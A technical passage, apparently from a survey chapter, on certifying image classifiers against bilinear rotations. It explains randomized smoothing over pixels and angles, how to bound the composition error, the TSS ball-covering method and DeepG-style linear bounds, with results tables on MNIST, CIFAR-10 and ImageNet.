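The interpolation weights do not have to be symmetric, because the quarter turn always comes last. One endpoint is also redundant, since T_45 x is T_(−45) x rotated by a quarter turn.

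The same trick doesn't reduce the range to 22.5 degrees for a network built for steps of 45 degrees. That would require T_45 T_θ = T_(45+θ), which fails for interpolated rotations. It would also require the network to be exactly invariant to T_45.

### A complete specification

The following example specifies an attacker for a classifier that takes colour photographs of 225 by 225 pixels.

1. The original x is the array after decoding, resizing and cropping, with whole-number values from 0 to 255. The attacker cannot act before this point.
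2. He chooses one angle θ, which can be any real number with −45 ≤ θ < 45 degrees.
3. The centre of rotation is the middle pixel, which is number 112 in each direction when the count starts at 0.
4. His program uses inverse mapping with bilinear weights, separately for red, green and blue.
5. Positions outside the array count as black pixels, and the program blends them with the outermost pixels.
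6. The output has the same size and the same centre as the input.
7. The program rounds each value to the nearest whole number, and halves upwards.
8. He rotates once and changes nothing else.

The attacker's set is then A(x) = {Q(S R_θ J x) : −45 ≤ θ < 45}, where Q is the rounding in item 7. The classifier first blackens every pixel more than 112 pixels from the centre, in both original and altered images, so item 5 has no effect on the label.

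The claim to prove is that, for a given x with a known label, the classifier gives this label to every array in A(x). If the classifier is also exactly invariant to quarter turns, the claim extends to all angles. The claim does not cover an attacker who tilts the camera, uses a bicubic editor, rotates the photograph before it is resized or saves the result as a JPEG. Covering a second rotation requires replacing item 8 and enlarging A(x) to all arrays Q(S R_α J Q(S R_β J x)) with both angles in the range. A guarantee about a received image x′ can use the same eight items, but the claim becomes that the classifier gives x′ the same label as every x whose set A(x) contains x′.

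## Robustness certificates when rotations do not compose

An attacker who applies a single bilinear rotation can produce any array on a curve parameterized by the angle. Testing a finite list of angles does not cover the whole curve, so a robustness proof must also account for the angles in between.

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input, is the approach that has scaled to the largest image classifiers. It was designed for small changes in pixel values, and its proof carries over to rotations only if they compose.

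### A vote over noisy copies

Take any classifier f. To label an array x, a program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the result, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent label. Let g(x) be the label that would win if the program could use infinitely many copies, and let p be the probability that f gives this label to one copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g gives the same label to every array whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

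R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and brightness ranging from 0 to 1, the radius R is 0.58.

The proof uses the fact that f assigns each array a fixed label, so replacing x by x + δ only moves the centre of the noise. In the worst case, the arrays with the winning label fill a half-space on the side away from δ, and the winning probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function and |δ| is the length of δ. This probability stays above one half as long as |δ| < R.

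The argument does not depend on how f works internally, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the black-box property of smoothing. This property lets the method apply to networks too large for other proofs. In practice, the program estimates a lower bound for p from a finite sample, at a stated confidence, and abstains if the vote is too close.

*Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness makes a model secure, describes the result as a guarantee against additive perturbations. A rotation can be written as an additive perturbation, but the difference between a photograph and its rotated copy usually has a norm far larger than any radius the vote can certify.

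### A vote over angles

Fischer and colleagues therefore randomize the angle instead of the pixels. The program draws β from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ degrees, runs f on T_β x, and again returns the most frequent label. If rotations composed, this label would be the same for T_γ x as for x whenever |γ| < σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 30 degrees and p = 0.9, that would cover rotations of up to 38 degrees. The proof would go as follows:

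1. To vote on T_γ x, the program evaluates f(T_β T_γ x) for random β.
2. By the composition law, T_β T_γ x = T_(β+γ) x.
3. Assign to each angle z the label f(T_z x). The vote on x samples this list of labels at angles centred on 0, and the vote on T_γ x samples the same list at angles centred on γ.
4. Only the centre has moved, so the winning probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |γ|/σ), which is above one half.

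Step 2 fails for bilinear rotation. The vote on T_γ x then uses arrays that have been resampled twice, and f may label them differently from the arrays in the vote on x, which are resampled only once. Fischer and colleagues state their theorem only for transformations that compose, and they make the substitution in step 2 without comment when they state what their proof must show.

To test how much the gap matters, they also computed the radius as if the theorem applied, for 30 images from each of several collections, and then rotated the images by random angles within it. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 30 images changed label inside their supposedly safe range. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, none did. With a circular mask and retrained networks, 10 of the CIFAR-10 images still changed label. No labels changed when they replaced the two rotations with a single rotation through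 β + γ, but this requires knowing the attacker's angle.

The vote over angles is still a good defence without a proof. An attack that tried 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees and kept the worst reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91 to 26 per cent. The vote was 85 per cent accurate on the same images.

### Absorbing the composition error

Step 2 needs less than equal arrays. It is enough that f gives T_β T_γ x and T_(β+γ) x the same *label*. Fischer and colleagues find a number E that bounds the composition error,

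|T_β T_γ x − T_(β+γ) x| ≤ E,

and use an inner classifier whose label is constant within distance E of T_(β+γ) x. The inner classifier is itself a vote over pixel noise, so the system runs one vote inside another. For a digit it draws 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies for each, which makes two million runs of the network. With E = 0.45 and pixel noise of 0.25, the inner vote has to be won with a probability of at least 96 per cent.

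For an image and a random β, E must bound the error at every angle γ that the attacker may use. The program computes this bound with interval arithmetic, applying the rotation to a whole range of angles at once to obtain, for each pixel, a range that certainly contains the true value. These ranges are too wide, but splitting the angles into smaller intervals tightens them. The bound is allowed to fail for a small share ρ of the random angles β, because the program can subtract ρ from p before it computes the radius. E also covers rounding to 8 bits.

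Rounding alone can make a bound like this necessary. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, study gamma correction, which raises each brightness value to a power. Two gamma corrections in a row exactly equal a single one, unless the program stores the intermediate image in 8 bits. They apply the same fix to CIFAR-10, with E around 0.2, and accuracy drops markedly.

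Without a mask and a blur, E would be far too large to give useful certificates for photographs. The table gives the largest composition errors that Fischer and colleagues observed when they left out one or both.

| Steps applied | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Mask only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |

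A vote with pixel noise of 0.5 that wins with probability 0.999 has a radius of only 1.5, and most of these errors are larger than that. The mask removes the corners, where one array can hold picture content and the other padding. It does not affect digits, whose corners are already black. The blur averages away the finest detail, which a second interpolation damages most.

Switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation did not help, even though bicubic rotation composes more accurately in repeated-rotation tests. To cover 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, E had to be 1.10 with bicubic weights, twice the bilinear value. This may be because interval calculations give wider ranges when the rule has negative weights, or because the blur already discards the detail that bicubic weights preserve.

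### Bounding every possible original

The same construction can certify an image x′ that has already been rotated. The vote on x′ samples the labels of the original x at angles centred on γ. If the vote's radius is larger than any angle the attacker may use, moving the centre back to 0 cannot change the winning label, so x and x′ have the same label. But E has to hold for x, which the defender doesn't have. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute, for every pixel, a range that contains its value in every possible original.

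In their example, rescaled to a grid with spacing 1, someone has turned a digit clockwise by between 23 and 26 degrees. The defender wants to know the original brightness v at (1.5, 1.5). The received pixel at (2.5, 0.5) has a value of about 0.9.

1. Turn the centre of the received pixel back by every angle in the range. Its source lies in a small box, with x between 2.030 and 2.105 and y between 1.425 and 1.555.
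2. Find the smallest bilinear weight w that the pixel at (1.5, 1.5) can have for a source in this box. The farthest corner is (2.105, 1.425), which gives w = 0.395 × 0.925 = 0.365.
3. The received value is w v plus the contribution of three other pixels, which is at least 0 and at most 1 − w. So v lies between 1 − (1 − 0.9)/w = 0.73 and 0.9/w = 2.47. Using the smallest weight gives the widest range, which is the safe choice.
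4. Brightness cannot exceed 1, so v is between 0.73 and 1. Do the same with every other received pixel that could have drawn on v, and keep only the values that all of them allow.

In this case the other pixels do not narrow the range further. A second pass can use the ranges just found for the three neighbours in place of 0 to 1, and Fischer and colleagues make ten passes. They split the angles into small pieces here too. If a piece leaves some pixel with no possible value, the attacker cannot have used any angle in that piece, so the program drops it. The program then bounds the composition error over all the originals that are still possible.

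On digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the system labelled 82 per cent correctly and proved for 81 per cent that the original had the same label. This took about 25 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on the votes. Without the blur, the certified share was 11 per cent. On ImageNet photographs the ranges are so wide that E is about 40, and anything above 2 is unmanageable.

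For received images, the defender can instead measure E on sample images in advance and choose a value that covers nearly all originals of a given kind. This certificate is weaker because it fails for the few originals that E does not cover. With E = 0.45, chosen to cover 99 per cent of digits, the system certified 91 of 100 digits rotated by up to 30 degrees.

### What the nested votes certify

The figures below for this method correct those in the conference version, which were wrong because of a programming error. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers the stated angle. These rows use a single value of E for a whole collection.

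| Images | E | Images that E covers | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Seconds per image | Attacker's angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 88% | 85% | 22 | all |
| CIFAR-10, 50 random angles | 0.55 | 99% | 28% | 19% | 90 | all |
| CIFAR-10, 200 random angles | 0.55 | 99% | 30% | 25% | 351 | all |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 62% | 50% | 100 | sampled |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 12% | 6% | 100 | sampled |

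Restricted ImageNet sorts a subset of the photographs into ten broad classes. Both ImageNet rows use sampled attack angles, so their results hold only against attackers who pick angles at random. These results include the 50 per cent that the paper's introduction gives as its main result.

Much of the accuracy is lost even at an angle of zero, where the nested votes with 200 angles certify 32 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, while the underlying network labels 56 per cent correctly. Fischer and colleagues say the main limit is the inner classifier's robustness to pixel changes. Computing E separately for each test image lowers it to an average of 0.34 on CIFAR-10, but raises certified accuracy at 30 degrees with 50 random angles only from 19 to 22 per cent.

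### Covering the curve with balls

*TSS* starts from the original image x and treats its rotated versions as a curve to cover. It does not vote over angles, so it does not need to compare two successive rotations with a single one.

The program picks evenly spaced angles α_1, α_2, … across the range, rotates x once by each, and runs a pixel-noise vote on every rotated copy. If all the votes return the correct label, each copy comes with a radius within which that label is constant. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest distance from any array on the curve to the nearest sampled copy. If

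M < R,

every array on the curve lies inside one of the balls, and the classifier labels all of them correctly.

To bound M, the program places a second, much finer set of angles between each pair of neighbours. At each of these angles, it measures the squared distances from the image rotated by that angle to the two neighbouring copies. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast these squared distances change with the angle. L grows with the contrast between adjacent pixels and with their distance from the centre. Between two points ℓ degrees apart, a function that changes by at most L per degree cannot rise more than Lℓ/2 above the average of its two end values. *TSS* adds Lℓ to the average instead, which leaves a margin. The square root of the largest bound is a safe value for M.

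The fine angles require only rotating the image, not running the network. For CIFAR-10, with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones in each gap, this calculation takes less than two seconds on average. The votes take more computation because the network runs on up to 10,000 noisy copies for each coarse angle, but the program stops early once a radius exceeds M or clearly won't.

This method has an advantage over the nested votes because M shrinks as the program samples more angles, whereas E cannot fall below the true composition error however long the program runs. But the method requires the original image, so it cannot certify an image that has already been rotated.

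*TSS* certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 30 degrees, taking roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image. The sample was 500 photographs, so the figure could be off by about four points. The certified classifier labels 46.2 per cent of unrotated photographs correctly, against 74.4 per cent for an ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attack in the paper the two are about level, at 37.8 per cent for the certified classifier and 37.0 per cent for the ordinary one. More noise would enlarge the certified radii but make images harder for the network to recognise. Doubling the noise cut the certified share to 20.0 per cent, and halving it cut the share to 9.8 per cent.

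The rotation defined in *TSS* does not round pixel values to 8 bits. A version that also allows a pixel change of length 0.05 and brightness changes of up to 20 per cent certified 26.6 per cent of ImageNet. Rounding can change an ImageNet photograph by much more than 0.05, so even this version does not cover a rotated image saved in 8 bits.

### Enumeration and linear bounds

Other methods also work only with single rotations of a known original and do not use the composition law. For nearest-neighbour rotation, a program can check every distinct output, since a finite image has finitely many. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, did this for ImageNet photographs, and Fischer and colleagues quote a time of 714 seconds per image for a range of only 2 degrees either way. The check is slow because there can be many hinge angles. The upper bound is 8m³, which is about 32 million over the full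 circle for a 224 by 224 image.

Bilinear rotation has no such list. Verifiers instead enclose each pixel's brightness between two straight lines in the angle θ. DeepG, a tool from 2019, finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles, and fit the line that lies as close as possible below all of them.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
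3. Use this rate to find how far the value could dip below the line between samples, and lower the line by that amount. If the gap is never negative at angles 0.1 degrees apart and changes by at most 0.2 per degree, lowering the line by 0.01 is enough.

A verifier then passes the linear bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get linear bounds on the final scores. If the lower bound for the correct class stays above the upper bounds for all the others, no rotation in the range changes the label. The bounds get looser at every layer, so tools split the range into small intervals.

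The lines reflect the fact that all pixels turn by the same angle. A cruder method gives each pixel a fixed interval of values, so it also allows arrays in which one pixel has its value at 2 degrees and its neighbour has its value at 9 degrees. *TSS* reports 20.2 per cent for such intervals on CIFAR-10 at 10 degrees, against 62.5 per cent for DeepG.

The next table compares DeepG with the smoothing methods, as reported in *TSS*. The networks and their training differ, so the gaps are not due to the proof techniques alone.

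| Images and range | Fischer and colleagues, E per image | DeepG | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 82% | at most 85.8%, for ±30° | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 37% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 22% | 10.6% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 16%, sampled angles only | none | 30.4% |

The circular mask does not help every method. When Fischer and colleagues added it to DeepG, DeepG verified 32 of 100 CIFAR-10 images, down from 65.

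### Work from 2024 to 2026

Recent progress on rotation itself has come mainly from better linear bounds. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound each pixel's curve with several line segments on each side instead of a single line, which fits the curve more closely. They report settling up to 32 per cent more verification cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier methods. However, the extra segments make the verifier's problem harder, and Cohen and colleagues find that the approach scales poorly to large networks.

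Super-DeepG, the tool that Cohen and colleagues published in 2026, keeps single lines but computes them up to 526 times faster than DeepG. DeepG solves a small optimization problem for every pixel and then searches repeatedly for the worst dip. Super-DeepG uses a direct formula and a fixed mesh of angles instead, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once. Cohen and colleagues report certificates on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, for networks without special training against rotations. Their intended application is runway detection during landing, for which they reject smoothing because its guarantees hold only with high probability.

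Neither paper's main results include certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, so the 30.4 per cent from 2021 is still the figure to compare with at that size.

Both papers consider a single bilinear rotation by any angle in a range, without rounding to 8 bits. Cohen and colleagues' formula treats positions outside the frame as black and blends them with the outermost pixels. Batten and colleagues allow a change of brightness and contrast after the interpolation. Taken literally, their formula for the attacker's set allows a different angle for each pixel, which would admit far more arrays than rotation produces. But their description in words and their linear bounds use one angle for the whole image, so this looks like a notation error. A proof for the larger set would also cover true rotations.

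Some recent certificates described as "geometric" do not concern pixel rotation. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the internal code that an image generator turns into a picture. Changes to this code add up exactly, so the smoothing proof applies without any E. The certificate covers the pictures generated from nearby codes, which may not include a rotated photograph.
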